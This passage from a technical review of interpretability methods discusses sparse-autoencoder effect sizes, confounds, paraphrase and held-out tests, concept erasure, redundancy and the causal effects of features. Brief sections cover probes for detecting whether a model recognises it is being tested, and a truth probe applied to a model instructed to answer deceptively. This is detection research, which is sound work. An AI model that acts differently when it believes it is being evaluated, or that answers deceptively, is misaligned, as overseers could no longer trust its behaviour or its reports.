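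The cue keeps a value of a − λ/2, however large k is. The rest of the reasoning is divided among k − 1 directions, so a typical component has size b/√(k − 1), which drops below λ/2 as k grows. The theorem states that the expected squared length of what the SAE keeps of this part is at most

b² × 2φ(u)/u, where u = λ√(k − 1)/(2b)

and φ is the standard normal density. Since φ(u) falls exponentially with u², so does the bound. Take a = b = 1, so that the cue and the rest are equally strong, and λ = 0.5. The exact values are then:

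| Directions the rest is spread over | Share of its squared length kept | Share of the cue's squared length kept |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42% | 56% |
| 16 | 15% | 56% |
| 100 | 0.2% | 56% |

Ma and colleagues prove a similar result for SAEs that keep only the K strongest features. Their theorem shows more than that SAEs drop weak signals, because the lost part is as strong overall as the cue and is weak only along each individual direction.

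But the model can't explain why a linear probe might succeed where SAE features fail. If ordinary text contains neither part, reasoning differs from it on average only along v₁, because g averages to zero. The best linear probe would therefore use the cue too. For the model to explain the probe's success, the spread-out part would need a nonzero average.

The assumption that g has no structure matters too. Real reasoning probably has recurring patterns, such as checking a result or splitting a problem into cases, and an SAE with thousands of spare features could learn some of them. The theorem also takes the dictionary as given and does not cover how training would find it. Ma and colleagues present it as motivation for their experiments, which are the stronger evidence.

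### Good reasoning or a finished answer?

The way researchers define the classes can also introduce a confound. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) took solutions written during reinforcement learning, in which a model receives a numerical reward for each answer. They labelled 1,000 high-reward solutions as good reasoning and 1,000 low-reward ones as bad, and trained an SAE on the activations of Llama 3.1 8B as it processed these solutions.

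They measured separation with the silhouette score, which is near 0 when two groups overlap and near 1 when each forms a tight cluster. With all 16,384 features, the score was 0.005. It rose to 0.79 after they kept only the features that individually separate the classes and compressed them into a low-dimensional map. This increase is partly circular, because they chose those features for separating the same texts they then scored. A general-purpose SAE for the same model produced no such clusters.

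The good and bad solutions also differ in formatting, with 99% of the good ones putting the final answer in a box, compared with 69% of the bad ones. By the on/off formulas, a feature that detects only the box would have d = 0.90 and an AUC of 0.65. That d is "large" by Cohen's labels and similar to the average d of the top reasoning features in Ma and colleagues' study.

Nagilla and colleagues trained a classifier on three surface properties: length, the presence of a boxed answer, and whether the reasoning section was properly closed. It reached an AUC of 0.70. A classifier that counts words and short phrases, without access to the model's activations, reached 0.83 in cross-validation and 0.75 on held-out texts.

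They conclude that the separation is mostly about whether a solution is complete. The evidence for this is mixed, because removing digits and answer formatting from the text left the word-count classifier at 0.83. Completeness may leave other traces in the text, or the classes may differ in topic or vocabulary. The experiment does show that surface text predicts the labels well, so a d of 0.9 in this dataset is not evidence that a feature represents good reasoning. Any study of this kind could easily include a classifier on the text alone as a check.

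### Matched contrasts

The most direct remedy is to build classes that differ only in the concept. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) does this for probes meant to detect whether a model "knows" it is being tested. Researchers usually train such probes on benchmark questions and ordinary chat messages, but benchmark questions also have a distinctive format, often with lettered answer options.

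Devbunova therefore varied the two properties independently, using four groups of prompts: tests in benchmark format, tests in casual format, user requests in casual format, and user requests that a language model had rewritten in benchmark format. She also matched the lengths of the benchmark questions and the casual requests. The table gives the share of each group that a probe on the residual stream of Llama 3.1 8B classified as a test.

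| Prompts | Probe trained on the usual contrast | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Tests, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Tests, casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| User requests, casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| User requests, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |

The usual probe, which took the whole residual stream as input, had learned the format, so the problem is not specific to single features. Searching for features with a high d on the same contrast would have favoured format features too.

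The experiment can't show that the second probe learned what a test is, despite its apparent success. Both groups of tests came from different datasets than the user requests, which all came from one collection of chats. With 4,096 dimensions to work with, a linear probe may well have learned to recognise the datasets instead. Devbunova's other results support this doubt. Both probes classified all 920 prompts from two safety benchmarks as ordinary use, although those prompts exist to test models.

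When researchers can't build matched classes, they can calculate d separately within each level of the suspected confound. In the GPT-2 audit, feature 17,491 fires on all the "keys" prompts and on virtually no others. Its d is large only when the two groups are pooled, because whether it fires gives almost no information about failure within either group.

### Paraphrases

A feature that represents a concept should respond to it in any wording. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) used this idea in *Beyond Token Scale* to compare kinds of SAE on Alibaba's Qwen3.5 9B. For each SAE, they chose one feature for each of five reasoning patterns, including backtracking (abandoning one approach and trying another). They fixed the features and their thresholds, then tested them on rewritten passages. Some rewrites kept the reasoning but removed words such as "wait", and others kept the words but removed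 the reasoning.

When passages were rewritten to show backtracking without the telltale words, two SAEs trained on individual tokens detected fewer than 5% of them. An SAE trained on activations averaged over passages of 32 to 512 tokens detected 66%. One of the token-level SAEs had the best results on the original passages, so testing only on those would have favoured the wrong method.

Averaging may help because a cue on one token in a hundred adds little to the average, while a weak signal on every token is preserved. This suggests that the failures Ma and colleagues found come partly from training SAEs on single tokens. However, the 66% figure is for only one of the five patterns, and it still leaves a third of the passages undetected.

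Failing a paraphrase test doesn't prove that a feature tracks surface wording. *Active Budget Can Kill Sensitivity* (Huang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) measured how often active features in TopK SAEs for GPT-2 stay active when the text is paraphrased. These SAEs keep only the k highest-scoring features on each input. Among rarely active features, the share that stayed active fell from 0.645 to 0.497 as k rose from 32 to 128, while common features were far more stable.

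Rewording a text can switch off a rare feature because many rare features score only just above the cut-off, so a small change in wording lets a competitor overtake them. Features closest to the cut-off switched off 94% of the time, and those farthest from it less than 1%. If a feature's score barely changed before the cut-off was applied, a researcher can conclude that the selection rule switched it off. This problem probably doesn't explain Ma and colleagues' results, because they paraphrased the texts that activated each feature most strongly.

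A feature can also fail a test because its description is inaccurate. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) notes that most earlier tests depend on an explanation, a word pattern or a list of concepts, and proposes a method that needs none of these.

### Held-out templates

Ordinary cross-validation would not have exposed the "keys" confound. If a researcher splits the 300 prompts at random, "the keys" appears in both the training and the test data, and the feature looks just as good on both. The prompts have to be split by the template or object used to generate them. A researcher could choose features on prompts that include "the keys" and test them only on prompts with the other seven objects. Feature 17,491 would barely activate on those test prompts, and its AUC would be about 0.5.

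For natural text, the equivalent is a dataset from a different source. Ma and colleagues ranked features by d on two reasoning datasets, one of hard mathematics problems and one of general questions. For the same model and layer, the two top-100 lists shared 11 to 32 features, far more than the one or so expected by chance but still a minority. The two datasets may call for different kinds of reasoning, which would explain some of the difference. Either way, a d from one dataset supports a claim only about the contrast in that dataset.

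## Can the concept still be read after the strongest features are removed?

A feature can respond to the concept itself, pass every check for confounds, and still be only one of many that carry the concept. This is true even if a probe on that feature alone performs as well as a probe on the whole space, as in Jiang's example of an answer written into two coordinates.

The ten redundant features from earlier each have d = 2.7, with a correlation of 0.9 between every pair. If a researcher deletes the strongest and trains a new probe, the other nine give D² = 9 × 7.29 / (1 + 8 × 0.9) = 8.00, compared with 8.01 for all ten, and the AUC stays at 0.977. If instead one feature has d = 3 and the others are useless and uncorrelated with it, deleting it lowers the AUC from 0.98 to 0.5. A top-1 probe nearly matches the whole-space probe in both cases, so the deletion test is needed to distinguish them.

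If the old probe still works after the deletion, the remaining features must carry the concept. If it fails, they may still carry it, and only a new probe can show whether they do.

### The sentiment neuron

In the best-known case, Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network on 82 million Amazon reviews to predict the next byte of text. Recurrent networks are an older design than transformers and update one internal state as they go through the text. This network's state had 4,096 units. The researchers then trained a linear classifier on the final state to tell positive reviews from negative ones.

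OpenAI's blog post *Unsupervised sentiment neuron* reports that the classifier used surprisingly few units, one of which was highly predictive. A threshold on that unit classified 92.30% of IMDB film reviews correctly, compared with 92.88% for all 4,096 units. If the values are roughly normal within each class, these figures correspond to d = 2.85 for the single unit and D = 2.93 for all the units. Radford and colleagues inferred that a single number holds almost all the sentiment information in the model.

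The figures support this if it means that the unit holds nearly everything the classifier could use. They don't show that the other units hold little, because the classifier had an L1 penalty, which tends to keep one or two of several redundant features and drop the rest. The classifier would probably have used few features whether or not the other units held much.

Donnelly and Roegiest (2019), in *On Interpretability and Feature Representations*, ran the missing test on the same network by training a new classifier on the 4,095 units other than the sentiment neuron. The table gives accuracy on four sets of reviews, three of them short.

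| Dataset | All units | Neuron deleted | Neuron alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stanford Sentiment Treebank (short) | 91.76% | 91.87% | 88.52% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (short) | 87.52% | 86.96% | 84.52% |
| Customer reviews (short) | 91.38% | 90.72% | 88.33% |
| IMDB (full length) | 92.28% | 91.77% | 91.46% |

Deleting the neuron lowered accuracy by at most 0.66 percentage points. On the Treebank, accuracy rose by a negligible amount. The accuracy of the neuron alone trailed that of all the units by about three points on the short reviews and by less than one point on IMDB, so the original claim was based on the dataset most favorable to it.

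Donnelly and Roegiest also trained 1,000 classifiers on the Treebank, each with 100 units picked at random. Most of them beat the sentiment neuron, though each used only 2.4% of the units. Sentiment in this network is therefore highly redundant, but it is also fairly concentrated, since the sentiment neuron alone gets within a few points of the best accuracy.

They deleted the neuron from the recorded state, not from the running network. Each unit influences the others at the next byte, so the other units may have gotten some of their sentiment information from this one. The results show that sentiment can be read without the neuron, but not that the network would still track sentiment if the neuron were disabled.

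### Erasing directions

Deleting units only tests the basis they belong to. To search the whole space, researchers erase directions instead. In iterative null-space projection (INLP), the researcher trains a linear probe with weights w and subtracts from each activation vector its component along w:

h′ = h − (w · h / ‖w‖²) w

The researcher then trains a new probe on h′, erases its direction too, and repeats this until a new probe does no better than chance. Some researchers treat the number of rounds as the number of directions the concept occupies.

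A second method, from *LEACE* (2023), needs no repeated rounds. *LEACE* proves that no linear classifier can beat a constant guess if and only if every class has the same average activation vector. The theorem covers all convex losses, including those that linear probes usually minimise. Equal averages are sufficient because a linear probe's average score over a class equals its score on the class's average activation. By Jensen's inequality, the average of a convex loss over a class is at least the loss at that average score. If the classes have the same average activation, they also have the same average score, so the probe does no better than one that gives every text that score.

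With two classes, a researcher can equalise the averages by editing along a single direction, the difference Δ between them. In the notation used above for D, with μ as the overall average, the LEACE edit becomes

x′ = x − [Δᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ) / D²] Δ

The bracketed term is the best linear probe's score, rescaled. Subtracting Δ times this term moves both class averages to μ and changes the activations less, on average, than any other linear edit that does so.

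The two methods can remove very different numbers of directions for the same concept. *LEACE* reports a test of both on 18 parts of speech in a BERT model with a 768-dimensional stream. The closed-form method removed 17 directions, the most along which 18 class averages can differ. INLP removed 360 in 20 rounds, and a new probe still did better than always guessing the most common part of speech.

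### What the number of rounds means

INLP removes the probe's direction, Σ⁻¹Δ, where Δ is the difference between the class averages and Σ is the noise covariance. This direction is the same as Δ's when the noise is equal in every direction. When the two directions differ, removing the probe's direction leaves part of the difference between the class averages.

In the earlier formality example, feature A has d = 1 for French, its helper B has d = 0, and the best probe is A − 0.8B. Erasing that direction leaves only 0.8A + B, which still separates French with d = 0.47 and an AUC of 0.63. A second round of INLP finds this remaining direction, so INLP counts two directions although only A differs between the classes.

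Jin, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Iterative Erasure Count Is Not an Affine-Invariant Concept Dimension*, prove a general version. Suppose a concept depends only on the sign of a number S, N is unrelated noise, and the activations are (S + aN, N). INLP stops after one round when a = 0 and after two for any other a. Yet for every a, one linear combination recovers S exactly, and an edit along a single direction removes it. Changing a only changes the coordinates that describe the same information, so the number of rounds can't be a property of the concept alone.

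In practice, the number of rounds can grow much further. Jin and colleagues simulated eight-dimensional activations with a two-dimensional concept. INLP took two rounds when they only rotated the coordinates, but the maximum of eight for all 200 random maps that also stretched them. They also copied the procedure from a study of video models that cited tens of successful rounds as evidence of a distributed representation. With 4,000 examples and a cap of eight rounds, the procedure took one round on unmixed coordinates and an average of 5.75 with a = 1.

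A low count is just as ambiguous, because it is the number of directions, not features. The table shows the results of both kinds of removal for the worked examples, assuming unlimited data.

| Features | AUC with all | AUC after deleting the strongest | Features to delete before nothing is left | Rounds of INLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 with d = 0.3, uncorrelated | 0.98 | 0.98 | 100 | 1 |
| 10 with d = 2.7, correlation 0.9 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 10 | 1 |
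| One with d = 3, the rest useless | 0.98 | 0.50 | 1 | 1 |
| One with d = 1 and a helper | 0.88 | 0.50 | 1 | 2 |

INLP takes one round for a concept spread over a hundred features and two for a concept in one feature with a helper. Jin and colleagues prove that the number of rounds stays the same under a change of coordinates if the procedure defines "perpendicular" using the covariance of the data and adjusts the probe's penalty to match. In the eight-dimensional simulation, this version always took two rounds. They stress that using covariance is still a choice, and that there is no special reason to think it reflects meaning.

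### Errors in the erasure itself

Extra rounds of erasure may also be needed because the probe's direction was badly estimated. In the earlier example, with 2,304 coordinates, equal noise and D = 2, the concept occupies a single direction, but a nearest-mean probe trained on 1,000 texts per class reaches a separation of only 1.36. Squared separations along perpendicular directions add up to D², so erasing the probe's direction leaves a separation of √(4 − 1.36²) = 1.47, which corresponds to an AUC of 0.85. Even with 5,000 texts per class, the AUC after erasure is 0.73.

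A researcher who trains the new probe on the same 1,000 texts would not see this, because the class averages on those texts are now exactly equal. Jin and colleagues therefore use one set of examples to find the direction, a second to train the new probe, and a third to test it.

Even when two classes have equal averages, there can also be classifiers that separate them but that ordinary training won't find. Suppose a feature is always 1 on non-French texts, while on French texts it is 0 in 90% of cases and 10 in the rest. Both averages are 1, so a logistic regression on this feature gives it zero weight. But a threshold at 0.5 classifies 95% of the texts correctly, and the feature's AUC is 0.10, or 0.90 with its sign reversed. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) makes the general point that a linear score can still have an informative AUC when the class averages are equal. SAE features are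 skewed in this way, so after an erasure it helps to score them individually as well as retrain the probe.

### AI-written text in BERT

Blicharz and Grunwald (September 2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of AI-Text Detection Neurons in Frozen BERT*, compare small and large probes. Their comparison resembles the removal test but answers a different question. They looked for the parts of BERT that distinguish AI-written text from human text. For each of six text generators, they took 3,750 AI-written and 3,750 human texts and recorded one token's vector after each of BERT's 12 layers, which gives 9,216 numbers per text. They call these numbers neurons, though they are coordinates of the residual stream.

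They trained an L1-penalised probe on 15 training splits and kept the neurons it selected in at least 12 of them, which left 45 to 62 neurons per generator. They also trained an ordinary probe on all 9,216 neurons.

Blicharz and Grunwald replaced the neurons selected in each split with their average values and reran the full probe without retraining it. Accuracy fell by at most 0.11 points for five generators and by 1.06 points for Cohere's model. The probe still worked, so the other neurons must carry most of the signal, and Blicharz and Grunwald rightly call it redundant. Some of that redundancy comes from the set-up, because the same coordinate in neighbouring layers tends to hold similar values.

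In a second experiment, they did the reverse and replaced everything except the stable set with averages. Their "gap" is the difference between the full probe's accuracy in this condition and the accuracy of a new probe trained on the stable neurons alone. The last column counts the neurons that individually have an AUC above 0.7 or below 0.3.

| Generator | Full probe, all neurons | New probe, stable neurons | Full probe, stable neurons | Gap (points) | Neurons strong alone |
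|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 98.8% | 97.2% | 96.8% | 0.4 | 491 |
| Mistral | 97.1% | 93.4% | 92.5% | 0.9 | 238 |
| LLaMA | 98.6% | 96.0% | 94.9% | 1.1 | 308 |
| GPT-2 | 95.9% | 91.3% | 87.7% | 3.6 | 86 |
| Cohere | 90.5% | 86.5% | 82.1% | 4.4 | 38 |
| MPT | 97.2% | 94.4% | 89.7% | 4.7 | 784 |

Blicharz and Grunwald conclude that the signal is more distributed for the last three generators. They link this to GPT-2 and MPT being base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions. But Cohere's model was trained to follow instructions, so the split is less clean than they describe.

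Their conclusion about distribution doesn't follow from the gap. Both probes use only the stable neurons, so the gap measures how far the full probe's weights on those neurons are from the best weights for those neurons alone. It can be large even when nothing outside the stable set carries the concept. Suppose we add an exact copy of B to the earlier example, with A and B as the stable set. A new probe on A and B uses A − 0.8B and is right 79.8% of the time. A full probe with an L2 penalty splits the correction between B and its copy, using A − 0.4B − 0.4 × copy. With the copy averaged out, it is right 75.6% of the time. The gap is 4.2 points, although the copy has no information about French.

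The gap can also be zero when the concept is highly redundant. If the stable set is one of the ten redundant features, the full probe weights all ten equally. Averaging out the other nine leaves a positive weight on the tenth, so the probe classifies exactly as a new one would.

Other figures from the study don't support the split either. GPT-4 has the smallest gap but 491 neurons that individually detect its text well, while Cohere has one of the largest gaps but only 38 such neurons. Using only the stable neurons, which does test whether they suffice, loses 1.6 points for GPT-4, 2.6 for LLaMA, 2.8 for MPT, 3.7 for Mistral, 4.0 for Cohere and 4.6 for GPT-2, so MPT falls between two instruction-trained models. To compare how widely the signal is spread, Blicharz and Grunwald would have to delete growing numbers of the best neurons and train a new probe each time.

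### Redundant across layers

A concept can also recur from layer to layer. *The Concept Allocation Zone* (Henry, 2026) tracked seven concepts, including negation and credibility, through the layers of 35 models. Henry predicted that removing a concept's direction would work best in the middle of the layers where the concept forms. The prediction failed, which he explains by sorting the models into two groups. In Pythia, GPT-2 and OPT, the direction persists through the later layers, and removing it has much the same effect at any of them. He calls this redundant encoding. In Qwen and Gemma, which he says use sparse encoding, the choice of layer matters more.

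"Redundant" has a different meaning here. The residual stream is a running sum, so a direction that one layer writes stays until a later layer cancels it. French could be held in a single feature at every layer of GPT-2 and still be redundantly encoded in Henry's sense. Likewise, he places Gemma in the sparse group but describes Gemma 2's code as distributed, because removing a single direction has only a weak effect in that model.

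Henry warns that the two groups also differ in age and architecture, so his data can't show that encoding strategy is what matters. He describes the redundant models as older, with absolute position encodings, and the sparse models as newer, with rotary encodings, although Pythia uses rotary encodings too. In the corrected version of August 2026, he withdrew his claim that a concept's profile across layers predicts which group a model belongs to.

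He acknowledges that the removal test is circular as well. He erases the difference between the class averages and then measures the distance between them. That distance is zero at the edited layer for any concept in any model, so only separation that reappears by the final layer is informative. His measure can also miss a readable concept, because it divides the distance between the averages by the total spread in all directions. In the earlier example of a concept along a low-variance direction, the measure would be about 0.03, though a probe reaches an AUC of 0.98. A new probe at the final layer would detect such a concept.

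## Does a large effect size show that the model uses the feature?

A large effect size does not show that the model uses a feature, because effect sizes compare activations and don't measure what later layers do with them. In Jiang's example, a model writes an answer into two coordinates. Both have the same d, and a probe could use either. But if the later layers read only the second coordinate, the model's output changes when that coordinate is changed and not when the first is.

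### The effect of changing a feature

In *What Do Sparse Autoencoder Feature Discovery Scores Identify?*, Yifeng Guo, Yanran Li and Xiang Chen work out how far the effect of changing a feature can differ from what the activations suggest. H is a text's activations at one layer, excluding the first token. F(H) is the output that the later layers compute from H, such as the log-probability of the right answer. An intervention adds an edit Δ(H) to the activations. Steering along a feature's direction v with strength ε adds εv for every text. Deleting the feature adds −fv at each token, where f is the feature's value there.

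The intervention's first-order effect is

α = E[Δ(H)ᵀ ∇F(H)]

The gradient ∇F(H) gives the rate at which the output changes as each coordinate of H increases. Its product with the edit gives the predicted change for one text, and E averages over texts. The prediction is nearly exact for small edits but can fail for large ones, because the gradient changes along the way. Computing the gradient takes one backward pass through the model per text, as in training.

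### What the activations leave open

Suppose two texts have activations (x₁, x₂) of (0, 0) and (2, 0), and the model's outputs for them are 0 and 1. The later layers might compute 0.5x₁, 0.5x₁ + 5x₂ or 0.5x₁ − 5x₂, which all give the same outputs on these texts because x₂ is always 0. A feature with the direction (0.6, 0.8) has the same scores on these texts in all three cases, but steering along it by one unit would change the output by 0.3, 4.3 or −3.7 respectively.

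Guo and colleagues prove a general version. If the average edit has any component outside the directions along which the observed texts differ from one another, then the observed activations and outputs are compatible with every possible first-order effect, positive or negative. No d, AUC or probe weight can narrow the range of possible effects, because all the candidate functions produce identical data. The theorem concerns which functions the data rule out, and trained models may well behave more regularly than the functions that remain.

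With few texts, an edit can easily fall outside the range they cover, because n texts differ along at most n − 1 directions. Guo and colleagues compared prompts with the same task, answer and length, so each group had at most 11 prompts. Almost the whole length of a steering edit typically lay outside the directions that the group covered. Texts that varied in every direction would remove this particular obstacle, but anyone with access to the model's weights can compute the gradient instead.

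### Why a probe mispredicts the effect

A linear probe can also predict what an intervention will do. The researcher fits a line relating the output to the feature's score across texts, then multiplies its slope by the average change that the edit makes to the score. If ρ is this prediction, Guo and colleagues show that

ρ − α = s + c − e

The term s comes from curvature. A probe's slope compares texts that may be far apart, whereas the gradient measures the effect of a small change at each text. Suppose a feature is −1 on half the texts and 1 on the rest, and the output is its cube. The line through the two points has a slope of 1, but the gradient is 3 at both, so the probe underestimates the effect of a small change. If the output instead levels off at both ends, the probe predicts a large effect where a small change does almost nothing.

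The term c comes from quantities that vary together across texts but that the edit doesn't change together. In Jiang's example, a probe on the first coordinate picks up the effect of the second, so it predicts that raising the first by 1 will raise the output by 1. The actual effect is 0. The same error arises when the edit changes tokens that the probe doesn't take as input.

The term e arises when edits are largest on the texts where the output is most sensitive to the feature. Suppose a feature is 0 on half the texts and 2 on the rest, and the output is a quarter of its square. Deleting the feature changes its value by −2 on the second half, where the gradient is 1, and leaves the first half unchanged. The first-order effect is the average of 0 and −2, which is −1. The probe instead multiplies the average edit, −1, by its slope of 0.5, which gives −0.5, and e accounts for the difference.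 Steering makes the same edit to every text, so e is zero.

| Example | Probe's prediction (ρ) | First-order effect (α) | Actual effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Curved output, add 1 to the feature | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Two copies, add 1 to the unused one | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Uneven edit, delete the feature | −0.5 | −1 | −0.5 |

In the last row, the probe is right and the first-order effect is twice as large as it should be, because deletion is a large edit and the function is curved. So a gap between a probe's prediction and the first-order effect is evidence against the probe only where the first-order effect is accurate.

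### Tests on four models

Guo and colleagues tested the two predictions on GPT-2, Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Llama 3.1 8B, with one SAE for each. The eleven tasks included naming a country's capital, finding antonyms and adding numbers. For each task, they selected features using a statistic that measures how much a feature helps predict the output, accounting for its correlations with other features. They then deleted the features one at a time on new prompts and compared the actual change in the answer's log-probability with each prediction.

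| Model | Gradient predicts the right sign | Probe predicts the right sign | Correlation of the gradient's prediction with the real change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 92% | 21% | 0.94 |
| Gemma 2 2B | 91% | 22% | 0.60 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 93% | 17% | 0.57 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97% | 35% | 0.97 |

The gradient almost always predicts the direction of the change correctly, but on the Gemma models it predicts the size much less accurately.

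The probe does worse than chance partly because it reads only the last token. It therefore predicts no change for a feature that is inactive on that token, and Guo and colleagues counted a prediction of zero as a miss. Roughly 30% of the features they selected on GPT-2 and the Gemma models never fired on the last token. Probes that average a feature over all the prompt's tokens mostly avoid this problem, but their predictions still had the opposite sign to the first-order effect in 16% to 54% of cases and were typically 3 to 18 times too large.

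The gradient also correctly predicted the sign of the effect of small steering steps for all 380 combinations of feature and task. This is weak evidence, because the steps typically changed the answer's probability by less than 0.1%, and a gradient is bound to be accurate for such small changes. When the researchers steered by five times a feature's highest natural value, the gradient's prediction was off by more than half for most of the features they selected.

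A feature can rank high on a selection statistic and still have little effect on the model's answer. After "In Turkey, people commonly speak", Gemma 2 9B gives "Turkish" a probability of 0.349. The selection statistic had picked 39 features for questions of this kind. Deleting the top-ranked one moved the probability only to 0.353, although this edit was four times as large as deleting the 23rd. Deleting the 23rd raised it to 0.403, so that feature had been making the right answer less likely. The gradient predicted both changes closely. On similar prompts about Lebanon and Italy, deleting the 23rd feature again had the larger effect, but raised the probability by less than 0.02. Guo and colleagues chose this example after seeing their overall results, using a rule that only accepted cases where selection by gradient had done better, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

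A more informative comparison covers 28 combinations of model and task. For each, it deleted sets of up to ten features, chosen in several ways, on held-out prompts. Sets chosen by first-order effect changed the output more than sets chosen by correlation in all 28 cases, and more than sets chosen by the raw difference in class averages in 24. Correlation is the closest of these to an effect size, because with a yes-or-no label it ranks features in the same order as |d|. Features chosen for their effect should have larger effects, but the advantage was large. Depending on the model, they changed the output about 2.5 to 16 times as much as the sets chosen by correlation.

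### Features that a probe relies on

Even when a probe works well, the model may not use the features that the probe weights most. *Decodability is Not Causality* tests this with a truth probe on Gemma 2 9B, instructed to answer factual questions deceptively. The paper ranks SAE features by how closely each direction aligns with the probe, and separately by how sensitive the model's choice between "True" and "False" is to each feature. The two top-100 lists shared 12 features, while fewer than one would be expected by chance.

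Deleting 16 features that ranked high on both lists flipped the answer on 13% of statements, and deleting 54 flipped 27%. Deleting equally large sets of features that ranked high only for the probe flipped 6%, and deleting random sets flipped 1%. Almost all the flips went from "True" to "False", which suggests that the shared features supply evidence for "True".

The gap was smaller, at 12% against 8.5%, on statements the researchers had not used for ranking. The probe ranking also ignores how active each feature is on these statements. When the researchers ranked features by both activity and alignment, deleting the top 16 flipped 17.6% of answers. Much of the mismatch therefore comes from reading a probe's weights in isolation.

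### Input features and output features

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, distinguish features that track the model's input from features that change its output. They project each feature's direction directly onto the model's vocabulary and list the 20 tokens it promotes most. A feature's input score is the share of its strongest activating tokens that are on this list. To get the output score, they amplify the feature while the model reads the neutral prompt "In my experience," and measure how much more likely the model becomes to continue with a token from the list.

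In Gemma 2 2B, one layer-8 feature fires on the word "primary" and has an input score of 0.82 and an output score near zero. When Arad and colleagues steer with it strongly, the model repeats "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A layer-22 feature that promotes "hair" has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81, and steering with it produces fluent text about hair.

They scored 100 random features from each layer of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the first half of the layers, input scores were high and output scores were near zero. In the last third the pattern reversed, and few features scored high on both. A search by d is based only on where a feature fires, so it can easily return an input feature. It may also find output features, because a feature that promotes "hair" probably fires just before that word in texts about hair.

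Steering works better when features are filtered by output score. Without a filter, the steered texts contained an average of 0.5 to 0.6 of the tokens a feature promotes, compared with 1.1 to 1.4 under the strictest filter. This test is partly circular, because the output score also measures how much a feature promotes those tokens. The benchmark of Wu and colleagues is a better test because it also rates whether the text is fluent and follows the instructions. The table gives average ratings for the instruction-tuned Gemma 2 9B.

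| Method | Layer 20 | Layer 31 |
|---|---|---|
| SAE features, as Wu and colleagues reported | 0.191 | 0.140 |
| SAE features, rerun without a filter | 0.293 | 0.387 |
| SAE features with output scores of at least 0.1 | 0.546 | 0.470 |
| ReFT-r1, an intervention trained on examples of each concept | 0.630 | 0.401 |
| LoReFT, another trained intervention | 0.777 | 0.764 |
| Asking for the concept in the prompt | 1.075 | 1.072 |

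The two- to threefold improvement that Arad and colleagues describe is relative to earlier published results. Compared with their own unfiltered run, the gain is about 1.9 times at layer 20 and 1.2 times at layer 31. The filter also seems to drop concepts whose features score low, so the filtered average may cover easier concepts. The evidence still favours choosing features by their effect on the output if the goal is to steer.

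### Known and unknown entities

High effect sizes do not guarantee that steering will work. Ma and colleagues selected reasoning features by d and tested them. They also ran a small steering study, in which benchmark scores barely changed.

In *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration*, Vicentino looked for features in Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B that distinguish people, places and other entities the model knows from ones it doesn't, and compared a single feature, whole-space probes and the effect of steering. The best SAE feature had an AUC of 0.814 (95% CI 0.731–0.898), and a regularised probe on the next layer reached 0.887 (0.823–0.941). Vicentino calls the two statistically indistinguishable, but overlapping intervals don't show that the detectors are equally good. If both were scored on the same entities, comparing their errors entity by entity would be a more sensitive test.

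One feature detects unknown entities with an AUC of 0.814, but steering with it had no effect on how well the model's refusals matched what it knew. The AUC shows that the information is easy to read, and the steering result gives no sign that the feature controls refusal.

Deleting 200 features together, 0.3% of the dictionary, had an effect four to eight standard deviations beyond that of deleting random sets. When Vicentino had a language model check the answers, wrong answers on known entities had risen from 62% to 77% and correct ones had fallen from 8% to 0%, so the deletion had made the model invent more answers. A larger effect than random deletions produce therefore shows that the features affect something, but a researcher still has to check whether the behaviour changes in the way the concept predicts. The starting accuracy of 8% also makes it doubtful that the model knew these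 entities well.

### Why deleting a feature may change nothing

A model may use a feature even when steering or deleting it has no effect, because other features may be able to do the same job. The table below shows the share of a behaviour that disappears after a deletion in four invented models.

| How the model uses A and B | Delete A | Delete B | Delete both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0 | 0 | 0 |
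| Only A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Each does half the work | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Either is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 |

If either of two features is enough for a model, deleting them one at a time has no effect, just as if the model used neither. The failed ablation in the GPT-2 audit is ambiguous for this reason, since it removed only one of ten features that probably respond to the same word. *Many Are My Names* (2026) gives redundancy across SAE features as a reason to steer in both directions instead of deleting. Steering avoids the problem of leftover copies, but it tests whether a feature can control the model's behavior, not whether the model normally uses it.

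An average effect of zero can also come from effects that cancel out across inputs. *Sparse Autoencoders Encode Both Concepts and Functions* (2026) cites earlier findings that steering works differently on different inputs and sometimes has the opposite of the intended effect.

The best evidence for compensation comes from attention heads, the parts of a layer that move information between tokens, rather than SAE features. In *Conditional Co-Ablation*, Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) studied how GPT-2 small completes "Mary and John went to the store; John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Three heads are mainly responsible for producing the name. With all heads intact, the model scores the right name 2.57 higher than the wrong one. Removing the three heads lowers this margin by only 0.28, because eight backup heads compensate. Removing all eleven does 1.9 times as much damage as the individual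 removals added together.

Studying the intact model doesn't always reveal such backups. Gong and colleagues prove that a perfectly dormant backup and a part that does nothing can have the same activations, the same gradients and the same effect when removed alone. The first-order effect α has this limitation too, because it can correctly predict that a given intervention on a feature will change nothing even when that feature would matter if another were missing.

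Gong and colleagues remove the main heads, then score each remaining head by the effect of removing it as well, minus the effect of removing it alone from the intact model. This score identified the eight known backup heads with an AUC of 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best method that uses only the intact model. When the researchers instead began by removing other sets of three heads whose removal did similar damage, the AUC fell to about 0.40, so the backups are specific to the heads they replace.

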